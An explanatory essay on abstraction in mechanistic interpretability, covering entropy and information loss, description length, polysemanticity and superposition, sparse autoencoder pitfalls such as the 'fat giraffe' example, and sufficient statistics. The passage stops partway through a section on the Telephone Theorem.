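# Abstraction in interpretability: what a summary of a network's internal state can leave out

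## What a summary variable is and what it leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Developers set up a training process that determines the numbers inside the network, rather than writing the steps by hand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network when their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A large network computes too many numbers for anyone to follow one by one, so interpreters replace them with a few variables that ignore most of the detail. This is called abstraction. It is useful only if the omitted detail did not matter, which is often hard to know.

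A network takes an input X, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, before producing an output. These activations make up its internal state. The part of the network under study is called a unit. The simplest unit is a neuron, which contributes one number to the list. A summary variable Z = f(X) is any quantity that takes the same value for many different inputs, such as whether a particular neuron is above zero. It sorts the inputs into groups that share a value of Z, and this grouping is called a partition. The discarded detail is whatever distinguishes the inputs within a group. The same terms apply when the interpreter starts from an internal state instead of an input.

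Single neurons often make poor units of analysis because many are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated kinds of input). Researchers therefore also study directions. A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations, which gives one number for each internal state. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Sharkey and colleagues consider it well supported for some concepts, but they also consider it false that every concept is represented this way in some models.

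Researchers look for candidate directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate two-layer network that approximates an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The part of the state that this sum fails to reproduce is called the reconstruction error.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives everyday examples of abstraction in *Public Static*. Each molecule in a container of gas has a position and a velocity, but if the gas is near equilibrium, we can predict its pressure very precisely from just the temperature, the volume and the number of particles. Similarly, the wires of a logic gate on a chip carry continuous voltages, but an engineer can treat both 0.01 V and 0.02 V as logical zero and work out the gate's output from its inputs without considering the transistors. Even this very successful abstraction occasionally fails, because noise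 in the wires can produce a wrong output.

### Counting the dropped detail in bits

Probability theory offers a unit for the amount of detail that a summary drops. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits of information. The mathematical physicist John Baez (2024), in a short introductory book on entropy, uses the example of three fair coins: the result "heads, tails, heads" has probability 1/8, so whoever hears it learns three bits. The entropy of X is the average of this quantity over the values that X can take:

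H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average number of bits still missing about X for someone who already knows Z. To compute it, take the entropy within each group of the partition, then average over the groups, weighting each by its probability. When Z is computed from X, the two parts add up exactly:

H(X) = H(Z) + H(X|Z)

The reason is short. Anyone who knows X also knows Z, so the pair (X, Z) holds no more information than X alone, and one way to state the pair is to give Z and then whatever is still missing about X. (None of this concerns description length, the number of bits or words that it takes to state the rule f.)

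Suppose a network receives one of 1,024 equally likely images, so that H(X) is 10 bits, and a unit is active on 256 of them. The summary "active or not" has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Identifying the image then takes 8 more bits if the unit is active and 9.58 more if it is inactive, when 768 candidates remain. The average, weighted by one quarter and three quarters, is 9.19 bits. The summary therefore keeps less than a tenth of the information about the image. A different unit could not do much better, since a yes-or-no summary holds at most one bit.

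There is a strong case for measuring loss as H(X) − H(Z). In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) prove that this is the only measure, up to the choice of unit, with three desirable properties. First, the total loss over successive steps is the sum of the losses at each step. Second, if a weighted coin decides which of two processes to run, the loss is the average of their losses, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Third, a slight change in the process changes the loss only slightly.

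The adding-up property is useful in interpretability because simplification usually happens twice. The network reduces an image to an activation, and then the interpreter reduces the activation to a verdict like "active". If the unit above takes 64 equally likely values, each on 16 images, the network's step loses 4 bits, though other units may still carry them. The interpreter's rounding loses another 5.19 bits, which is more than half of the total loss.

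Baez and colleagues also give the example of a function that sends two points, a and b, to the same place. The function loses one bit of information if a and b are equally likely, but none if a is certain, even though it merges the points in both cases. The amount of information a summary loses therefore depends on the distribution of inputs. A unit that responds identically to dogs and wolves loses nothing by merging them on a collection of photographs without wolves, but that result doesn't show how much it would lose on a collection that includes them.

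The bulk description of hydrogen at standard temperature and pressure leaves out about 23 bits of information per molecule, a figure Baez calculates from the gas's entropy. For a mole of hydrogen, about two grams, that comes to roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ bits. The three numbers in the description still predict the pressure, so the size of the loss cannot by itself be an objection to a summary.

### Few numbers can hold many bits

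Counting the numbers in a summary (three for the gas, one for a neuron or a direction) can be a very misleading way to judge it, because the infinitely many digits of a single real number can store any amount of information.

*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) shows how to encode a whole dataset in a single number. The method writes each data point in binary to τ places and joins the digits into one long number between 0 and 1. Multiplying that number by 2 to the power kτ and dropping the whole-number part moves the digits of point k (counting from zero) to the front, which recovers the point with an error below 1/2^τ. A refinement of the method gives a smooth formula with one adjustable parameter. By choosing that parameter, Boué makes the formula draw animals, play a voice saying "Hello world" and produce small colour images. Encoding a thousand data points at 8 bits each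 takes about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits, far more than a standard computer number format can hold. The formula encodes the data without learning from it, and Boué shows that it fails on points outside that data.

Fixing the precision of each number limits how much information it can hold. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) counts d numbers at τ bits each as an encoding of dτ bits. One activation stored at 16 bits can therefore hold at most 16 bits, and a state of 4,000 activations at most 64,000. The entropy may be far lower. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) considers a variable that takes one of two numbers and has an entropy of one bit, although a general real number needs infinitely many digits to write out. One bit can identify the right number only if the receiver already has both.

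Even the entropy of hydrogen depends on how finely we divide its possible states. The positions and velocities of its particles are continuous, and Baez notes that the entropy of a gas is well defined only because Planck's constant sets a unit of volume for them.

An interpreter risks choosing a summary that looks small but leaves nothing out. A single unrounded activation, for example, may well take a different value on every input in a data set. Its partition then has one input in each group, so H(X|Z) is zero and the activation's far decimal places preserve all the detail. Saying that "a single direction explains this behaviour" specifies only the summary's dimension. We can't tell how much detail the interpreter dropped without also knowing the precision at which the direction's value counts.

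### Exact parts and coarse wholes

Besides choosing summary variables, an interpreter has to decide how to simplify the network as a whole. In *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner distinguishes two ways of doing this. A subset explanation describes one part of the computation in full and omits the rest. A quotient explanation describes the entire network coarsely; the name comes from the mathematical operation of merging the elements of a set into groups. Jenner compares them to a chapter of a book and a summary of it. The chapter gives the exact text of one part but doesn't determine the rest, while the summary narrows down what the whole book could contain without determining the wording of any part.

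Jenner's standard example of a subset explanation comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Researchers traced the components it uses to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". They learned a lot about a narrow class of inputs. The familiar account of image networks is a quotient explanation. In this account, early layers detect curves, and later layers combine them into ears and then dogs. It covers nearly every image but doesn't predict any output exactly. An explanation can also fit both descriptions. When researchers worked out how a small network had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), they explained practically everything the network did.

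A quotient explanation in this sense still describes the inside of the network. Jenner excludes methods that treat the network as a black box and fit a simpler function to its behaviour. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between two kinds of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated distribution of inputs.

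A commenter on Jenner's post took the opposite view. In the commenter's account, a small part of a network works like a simple filter that applies to a great many stimuli, so studying it yields a quotient of the inputs. But a broad high-level model works only within some domain of validity, which is a subset of the inputs.

The commenter seems right about inputs, but Jenner's division still holds, since it mainly sorts explanations by how much of the computation they cover and how exactly they predict the outputs. (Jenner calls the link between the two a vague intuition.) An interpreter who has accounted for every incoming weight of a neuron has an exact description of that part of the network. But the neuron's value doesn't distinguish between images that produce the same value, so it describes the images very coarsely. An interpreter can therefore fully understand a neuron even though its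 value leaves nearly everything about the input undetermined.

### When dropping detail is safe

*Public Static* defines an abstraction as a high-level model that leaves out information but still gives correct answers to some set of questions. Wentworth points out that if the questions can be chosen afterwards to suit the summary, anything is an abstraction of anything. The interpreter therefore has to name the question first. A summary is sufficient for that question if it answers it as well as the full detail would, but it may be useless for another question.

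Two summaries can drop the same number of bits but differ in which questions they let an interpreter answer. Take a gate whose two inputs are independent fair coin flips and whose output is one when exactly one input is one. The full input has two bits, so an interpreter who keeps only the left input drops one bit, as does an interpreter who keeps only whether the inputs differ. The first can do no better than guess the output, while the second can predict it every time. If the question is instead what the left input was, the first interpreter always knows the answer and the second can only guess. Gauderis and colleagues make the general point that the quality of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities.

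Whether a summary is adequate depends as much on the range of inputs as on the question being asked. Treating voltages as zeros and ones works because the wires on a healthy chip normally stay near one of two levels. If a wire is held halfway between them, a difference of 0.01 V, which the engineer could rightly ignore before, may decide the output. Similarly, a summary of a network may leave out something that matters for an input unlike any in the interpreter's test set. Gauderis and colleagues allow the interpreter to measure faithfulness only over the data relevant to a task and to tolerate abstraction elsewhere. That is sensible as long as the resulting claim is limited to the same data.

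In the same framework, the interpreter also sets an error tolerance ε and requires each component of the network, when rebuilt from its explanation, to be within ε of the original. The interpreter chooses how to measure that distance, and it matters a great deal whether the measure is an average or a worst case. A summary that gives the wrong answer on one input in 10,000 has an average error rate of 0.01 percent, but its worst case is total failure. The average is probably what matters for compressing photographs. For someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour, that one input may be exactly what they need to find, and it barely affects the average. Conditional entropy doesn't solve this problem because it is also an average.

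Finally, whether it is safe to leave out detail depends on what people will do to the system. Physicists describe a fluid by dividing space into cells and keeping a few bulk quantities for each. *Public Static* observes that nobody expects this description to hold if someone pushes all the molecules in a cell into one corner. One response is to use a weaker test, which covers only molecular arrangements compatible with the bulk change in question. The same choice arises with networks, because an experimenter can switch a summary variable from "off" to "on" by setting the network to any internal state in the "on" group. An experimenter who edits activations directly can also create states that no input would produce.

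An explanation can pass a test on observed data but fail one that includes interventions. Under the definition that Gauderis and colleagues use, comparing an explanation with the network on naturally occurring data shows only that the two agree on observations, and causal claims also require comparing them under interventions. For example, two units might be active together on every input in the data, though only one affects the output. A summary based on the other unit would predict the output perfectly until someone changed one unit without changing the other.

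## Interpreting a unit versus telling all its inputs apart

To understand a unit, an interpreter needs the rule that assigns a value to each input. That rule may be only a few words long even when half a million inputs share the same value, and it may be as long as a book even when the value is just yes or no.

It therefore helps to distinguish the rule's description length from the information the unit keeps about its input, H(Z), and the information it drops, H(X|Z), because we can infer very little about the rule's length from those two quantities.

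### Four units and twenty coin flips

Suppose the input is 20 flips of a fair coin. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, all equally likely, so H(X) is 20 bits. The table compares four units given these flips. The rules for the first three units are in English, with each character, including spaces, counted as eight bits.

| Rule | Keeps | Drops | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "first flip" | 1 bit | 19 bits | 80 bits |
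| "number of heads" | 3.2 bits | 16.8 bits | 120 bits |
| "number of heads is odd" (parity) | 1 bit | 19 bits | 176 bits |
| A random yes-or-no table | about 1 bit | about 19 bits | 1,048,576 bits |

The number of heads in 20 coin flips has 21 possible values. It holds less than the 4.4 bits it would hold if those values were equally likely, because ten heads can come up in 184,756 ways and no heads in only one.

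We make the random table by flipping another coin once for each of the 1,048,576 sequences and recording the results. Almost exactly half of the entries will be "yes", so the unit's value keeps very nearly one bit. Stating the rule takes one bit per entry, and a cleverer notation would almost certainly not shorten it much. There are 2ⁿ possible tables of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ binary descriptions more than ten bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in a thousand can have such a description.

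A unit with a small output isn't necessarily interpretable. Three of the units keep one bit and drop 19, so H(Z) and H(X|Z) are the same for all three, yet two are trivial to understand and the third is practically impossible. The unit that counts heads keeps three times as much information as the random table does, but its rule is thousands of times shorter.

An interpreter can ignore 19 of the flips when explaining the first unit but none when explaining parity. Changing any one flip changes the parity, and someone who has seen 19 flips still has only an even chance of guessing it. The 19 bits that parity drops specify which of the 524,288 sequences in a group came up, so they don't correspond to 19 irrelevant flips. A method that explains units by finding the few inputs that affect them would correctly report that parity depends on all 20 flips, but it would miss the short rule.

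A short rule can also be very hard to find. Suppose a small program fills in the table by scrambling a secret number, as encryption software does. The rule is at most as long as the program and the secret combined, but someone who sees only the table may never discover it. Description length measures how much an interpreter has to state, and finding the rule may take far more work than stating it.

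### Reading the program instead of listing the inputs

A rule can be far shorter than the list of cases it covers. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah bases a general argument on this in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has roughly 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can understand the model by going through them.

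Programmers face the same difficulty when they reverse-engineer a compiled program without its source code, and they often succeed. They read its instructions, which don't grow in number with the possible inputs, instead of tabulating what it does on every input. Olah points out that a network's parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces, are also a finite description of everything the network does.

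But a parameter only specifies how one activation affects a later one. It means little if those activations are unexplained, just as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. The activations also form a high-dimensional space, so the exponential problem returns unless the interpreter can divide that space into variables and understand each one separately, as reverse engineers do with computer memory. Olah describes finding such variables as arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

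Covering only realistic images would still leave the interpreter with a great many dimensions, according to Olah, who was once invested in this approach. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, but an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side.

The argument shows that nobody has to enumerate the inputs, but it doesn't show that the variables will have short rules, because the random table has a finite description too. A network with enough parameters can store such a table. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions theoretical constructions in which a network looks up memorised labels by extracting binary digits, though its author doubts that training would produce them. Finite descriptions can also be enormous, since a hundred billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes. Olah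 expects interpreting a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

### An unfamiliar concept or an unrelated mixture

The plan depends on variables that an interpreter can understand one at a time, and many neurons don't seem to be like this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a hidden similarity using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron more active. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle shared property. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the interpreter has in effect 25 connections to explain and can't consider them individually.

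The leading explanation for polysemanticity, where a neuron appears to have several meanings, is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, each with its own direction) than it has neurons, so some neurons must help represent several features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that people too often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, even though neurons can appear to have several meanings for other reasons.

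A commenter on the post added a reason that concerns the interpreter more than the network. For example, a model that monitors a physical system might have a direction that tracks the system's thermodynamic entropy. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics would find that the direction becomes more active when the system warms up, and sometimes also when two separate pockets of different gases mix. The researcher would see two unrelated causes and call the direction polysemantic, although it tracks a single quantity. The post's author had at first grouped this with cases in which a computation has to mix natural concepts, but agreed that the interpreter's missing concept was more central.

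One of those other cases is small enough to check by hand. The post's author trained a network with four neurons to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network approximately uses the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

and its neurons supply the pieces from which it builds the two squares. An interpreter who varies x and y one at a time will wonder why a neuron responds to both. There is no superposition here, because the problem has exactly two dimensions. Someone who thinks in terms of x + y and x − y will find each neuron quite ordinary. The post suggests that the same thing happens in the modular-addition network that researchers had worked out almost completely, since part of that network's computation is also a multiplication.

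### Telling the two apart

If we only have a list of inputs that activate each unit, a unit that responds to warming and to gases mixing looks much like one that responds to cat faces and to car fronts. The two units differ in how they respond to inputs outside the list.

A single rule implies predictions about new cases. Suppose a partition separates half a mole of helium from half a mole of argon at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition raises the thermodynamic entropy by R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin. Heating the same gas at a fixed volume raises it by (3/2)R ln(T₂/T₁), which is the same amount if the temperature goes from 300 to about 476 kelvin. A direction that tracks entropy should therefore respond equally to both changes. It should also respond when a gas expands into an empty chamber, which involves neither warming nor mixing.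 An interpreter who has only a list of two items, warming and mixing, can predict neither result.

The cat-and-car neuron appears to fail this kind of test. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explanatory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether such a neuron represents sleekness. If it did, images of other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets, should also activate it. According to the post, researchers who ran experiments of this sort found that only cats and cars did. This is evidence against sleekness and any similar concept, but it can't rule out a shared property that nobody has thought of. The researcher without thermodynamics could have run the same kind of test on "warmth" and reached the wrong conclusion.

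Interpretability researchers have been puzzled by units that later turned out to be simple. Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 at first confused Olah and colleagues. Each responds to fine, rapidly changing patterns on one side of its patch of the image and smooth patterns on the other. These high-low frequency detectors seem to help find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. People don't usually have a word for that property, but one sentence can describe the whole family of neurons, and an experimenter can test that description by drawing new images.

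Researchers can also examine what later computation does with the unit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. According to an online review of the paper, one feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It is active on explicit sums, but also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. A list of those inputs would look like a jumble of arithmetic, bibliographies and tables, but the feature has the same effect on the output in all of them.

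Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* (2026) describes a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns the result back into a month, February. Months and plain numbers have little in common as text, but the network uses the same addition for both.

For the best-understood units, interpreters have evidence of both kinds. Olah and colleagues used seven tests on curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. They used feature visualisation, examined real photographs, drew synthetic curves, and rotated images, finding that as one detector stopped responding the next one took over. In the other three tests, which used the network's connections, they read the curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights, checked that later neurons for circles and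 spirals use the detectors as expected, and set weights by hand to build a working copy. But they don't rule out that some rare and quite different kind of image also activates these neurons.

### Any set of inputs can have a name

A sceptic may object that we can always get a single rule by inventing a word. If "carkitty" means anything that is a cat face, a cat leg or the front of a car, then the neuron in InceptionV1 has a single meaning and a one-word description that predicts new cases well. We could likewise name the random table "Bob" and state its rule in three letters.

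The reply is that description length is meaningful only relative to a vocabulary agreed on in advance. If someone introduces a new word, the length of its definition counts too, and the definition of "Bob" is 1,048,576 bits long. "Thermodynamic entropy" also needs a definition, but people can reuse the term for engines, chemical reactions and melting ice. If a definition takes 200 bits and each use shortens a description by 20, ten uses make up for the length of the definition, but a word that describes only one neuron is never reused enough to do so.

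How much the vocabulary matters depends on the length of the rule. If two people use different general-purpose programming languages, their shortest descriptions of the same rule differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. That amount is negligible beside a million bits, so the description of the random table is long in any ordinary language. But it may be decisive for the short phrases that interpreters write about neurons. For example, a physicist can describe the entropy direction in two words, while the commenter's researcher would need a list or would first have to learn thermodynamics.

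The choice of vocabulary affects numerical scores as well. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studies small artificial networks and measures how close each neuron comes to being monosemantic, that is, to having a single meaning. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score of neuron i is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ))

where hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the neuron's activation when only feature j is present, at unit strength. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and the paper calls it monosemantic above 0.999. Now apply the formula to the earlier examples. If the list of features contains "warming" and "mixing", and the entropy direction responds equally to both, it scores 0.5. If the list contains "rise in entropy" instead, it scores 1. A neuron that responds equally to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts scores one third, or 1 for someone who has put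 "carkitty" on the list. In a toy model the researchers construct the inputs from known features, so the list isn't in dispute. With a trained language model, the list is a large part of what the interpreter is trying to find out.

Olah runs into the same problem when trying to define a feature. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature, but then a "car and cat detector" qualifies just as well as a "car detector", and he thinks there is an important difference between them. Defining features as properties that people can put into words would exclude any that people don't understand. He prefers to define them as the independent units that a network's representation divides into, or as whatever would ideally get its own neuron if the network had enough of them, though he admits that the first definition is fuzzy.

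Those definitions shift the question from human vocabulary to the network. This seems right to me only up to a point, and the sceptic can still exploit that limit.

Suppose someone trains a network to flag every photograph that contains a cat or a car. Its later layers may well use "cat or car" as one variable, and a good description of that network would need a word for it. A set of inputs that is an arbitrary mixture in one network can therefore be a variable that another network uses.

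### The fat giraffe

An interpreter who lacks the concept for a quantity the network computes sees several meanings instead of one. An interpreter can also make the opposite mistake and find familiar concepts that the network doesn't compute with. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an example from the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq as a more biting critique of the field.

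Suppose a model draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty turn those numbers into a picture. If someone trained a sparse autoencoder on the later layers, using requests for many animals, Bushnaq guesses that its dictionary would contain entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger dictionary would add "fat giraffe". Each entry would look monosemantic, but the drawing layers have no separate procedure for giraffes. They would draw a unicorn if an experimenter set the fifty numbers to suit one, even if the model had never seen a unicorn in training, and nobody could tell this from the dictionary's list of animals.

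The dictionary is a valid description of the activations. If the requests cover 1,000 equally common animals, naming the animal takes 10 bits, while listing the fifty properties at 8 bits each takes 400. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later post written at Apollo Research, distinguishes two description lengths: the number of bits needed to describe the activations, and the complexity of the whole model's causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In this example, the animals give a shorter description of the activations, but the fifty properties give a simpler causal graph.

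The post reduces the problem to four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape independently. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn one for each object, because then only one entry is active at a time, whereas colour and shape would require two. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports an experiment in which autoencoders learned such combinations instead of the true features at every setting tested. This largely persisted even when 75 percent of the examples showed a true feature on its own. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) find in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that autoencoders which reconstruct activations accurately from few features often fail to be monosemantic, meaning that some of their features have more than one meaning.

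Several people in the thread disagreed with Bushnaq. One replied that a language model, unlike the drawing model, performs a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. A full set of variables for every task would include the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the politics of a newspaper columnist, and nearly all the variables would be irrelevant to any given text. So the variables are sparse across tasks even if many are active within one. A dictionary of limited size also has to leave room for the other tasks, so fifty properties may be a better use of its entries than 1,000 animals. This is a good reason to doubt that the drawing model is typical, but it doesn't show which description the dictionary will learn within a task.

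Another participant argued that if autoencoders merely pick up structure in the data, they should find equally good features in a network with random weights. The participant's group tried this with Pythia-70m, a small language model, and the features looked bad. The best ones responded to single words, and most were active on more than a tenth of the text with no obvious pattern. Later work, however, reported that autoencoders can produce interpretable features from random networks. According to a reply in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several researchers think this result is valid but partly due to the automated method of labelling features. Comparing trained and random networks doesn't directly test Bushnaq's claim, though. Training would give the drawing model its fifty properties, and animals would form clusters in them, so a trained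 network could yield much better features than a random one without using "giraffe" as a variable.

A network may also use both descriptions. Some of its circuits might retrieve facts about elephants, while others use only furriness to work out whether a guest with allergies is at risk. Bushnaq later described such a model. If the variables are animals, the facts are easy to follow, but the allergy rule has a thousand small connections. Using properties instead makes the allergy rule simple, but each fact about elephants then needs fifty connections. An interpreter would have to choose the variables separately for each circuit.

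### What "one meaning" requires

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several things. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* observes that work on sparse autoencoders often assumes that every variable a network represents will have a single meaning, and that people can interpret each one in isolation. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, lists five criteria that researchers use for this:

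- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- Its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet one criterion for monosemanticity and fail another. The paper argues that some criteria are only inconclusive evidence that a unit has a single meaning, and that others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. It treats only two conditions as part of monosemanticity itself. The unit must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

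These conditions give sensible results for most of the examples. The entropy direction passes if later layers use entropy, regardless of what the interpreter has studied. "Giraffe" fails for the drawing layers despite its tidy set of inputs. "Cat or car" passes in the network that flags both but fails in one that must distinguish them. Oddly, the random table seems to count as monosemantic if later layers use its answer as a single yes-or-no variable, even though its rule is a million bits long. A unit can therefore have one meaning in this sense and still be impossible for anyone to understand, which is a reason to report description length separately.

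The interpreter picks the "chosen level of detail", so the verdict depends on the question being asked, as it does with sufficiency. One variable may be enough to tell whether a network will draw an animal at all, but predicting what the tail will look like takes more.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) instead calls a unit monosemantic if its activation reliably corresponds to a specific semantic pattern. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, the paper reports a correlation of 0.71 between this consistency of meaning and the unit's stability, a property that its theory links to whether the unit represents one distinguishable thing. This suggests that stability could help interpreters find promising units. But a consistent "giraffe" entry would also score well on consistency, so a high score doesn't establish that later layers use the unit as a single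 variable.

### Where the examples run out

We know how the network works in each of these thought experiments because the person who proposed the experiment decided it. The commenter stipulated that the direction tracks entropy, and Bushnaq stipulated the fifty properties. An interpreter of a trained network starts with activations and parameters and has to discover which of these descriptions applies, if any.

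We can't determine how common each case is by argument alone. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives no concrete demonstration of polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model. Its author was unsure what such a demonstration would involve, but suspected that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers observe. The post recommends studying what counts as a natural feature by running experiments, or at least doing some mathematics, because philosophy won't settle the question.

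## Probability theory: when a small summary loses nothing that matters

We need experiments to find out which variables a trained network uses. But we can use probability theory beforehand to work out what a summary must keep to predict something as well as the full detail would.

Let Y be whatever the interpreter wants to predict. A summary f(X) is sufficient for Y if, for every x that can occur,

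P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | f(X) = f(x))

Someone who knows only a sufficient summary of X gives Y the same probabilities as someone who knows all of X. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. No summary of X can hold more information about Y than X does, and a sufficient summary holds exactly as much.

### Predicting the next flip

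Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 20 times and gets 14 heads. Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads, and suppose that every value of θ between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior). Any particular sequence with 14 heads and 6 tails has probability θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶, whatever its order. To predict the next flip, we average θ over all its possible values, weighting each by how probable it makes the observed sequence:

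P(next flip is heads) = ∫θ¹⁵(1 − θ)⁶ dθ / ∫θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶ dθ = 15/22 ≈ 0.68

All 38,760 sequences of 20 flips with 14 heads give the same probability, 15/22, that the next flip is heads. The number of heads is therefore sufficient for predicting the next flip, and we lose nothing by forgetting the order.

We can't reduce the summary any further than the number of heads. With k heads the probability is (k + 1)/22, which differs for every k, so merging two counts would make at least one prediction wrong. The same idea gives the smallest sufficient summary for any question: two inputs go in the same group exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for Y. This always works, but the summary isn't always small, because if every input leads to a different prediction, every group has one member.

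Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on how the data arise. If we already know that a coin is fair, earlier flips don't help predict the next one, so a summary that keeps nothing is sufficient. If the bias can drift, the order of the flips matters, because recent flips are more informative than old ones. Suppose, for example, we know that someone swapped the coin for another of unknown bias after the tenth of twenty flips. Only the last ten flips then help predict the next one. If there were 14 heads in total, the last ten flips could include 4 to 10 of them, so the probability that the next flip is heads could be anywhere from 5/12 to 11/12, and the total isn't enough to determine it.

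Changing the question has the same effect. The full sequence shows whether the third flip was heads, but the total gives only a 14/20 probability that it was.

### Paying for each bit

Under the uniform prior, all 21 possible counts are equally likely, so the count has an entropy of 4.39 bits. But knowing the count reduces our uncertainty about the next flip by only 0.25 bits on average, and even knowing the exact bias would reduce it by only 0.28. A one-bit summary that records whether there were more than ten heads still reduces it by 0.17 bits, more than two thirds of the reduction from the full count.

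The information bottleneck is a method for making this trade systematically. It looks for the summary T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where T may involve some randomness. The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the input, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it provides about the answer. The parameter β sets how many kept bits we are willing to pay for one bit of prediction. If β is 1 or less, we can't do better than keep nothing, because T never holds more information about Y than about X. As β grows, the best summary approaches a sufficient one.

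For the coin, suppose our only choices are to keep nothing, the yes-or-no answer or the count. Keeping nothing is best until β reaches about 6, the yes-or-no answer is best from there to about 44, and the count is best above that. If we allowed every possible T, many summaries would lie in between.

The interpreter has to supply both β and Y. In a trained network, Y is harder to choose, because we don't know in advance what the rest of the network will use from a given internal state. In his work on abstraction, Wentworth tries to derive Y from the system itself.

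### What is still relevant far away

In *Public Static*, Wentworth proposes letting Y be everything far from X. Two distant parts of a system usually interact only through many things in between, and noise in those things wipes out most of the detail. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because only their total mass, momentum and centre of mass matter at that distance. Similarly, the exact voltages on a chip affect anything more than a few microns away only through the numbers they represent. The summary f(X) should therefore be sufficient for every Y that isn't close to X. This prevents us from choosing the questions afterwards to suit the summary, provided we know what "close" means.

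The natural abstraction hypothesis builds on this idea. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) describes it as the claim that small high-level summaries of the world exist and that many different cognitive systems learn to use the same ones. In the paper's example, a mouse fleeing from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because the effects of the hairs soon disappear in noise. An animal or machine with different goals would have to ignore the hairs for the same reason. If the hypothesis holds for neural networks, researchers can expect to find variables in them that people recognise.

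*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It is named after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line of people. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each depending only on the one before. The information that Mₙ holds about M₀ never increases from one step to the next and can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far enough down the line, each step therefore loses almost none of it.

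The theorem describes what can carry the information that remains. If a step loses no information at all about M₀, there must be functions f and g such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

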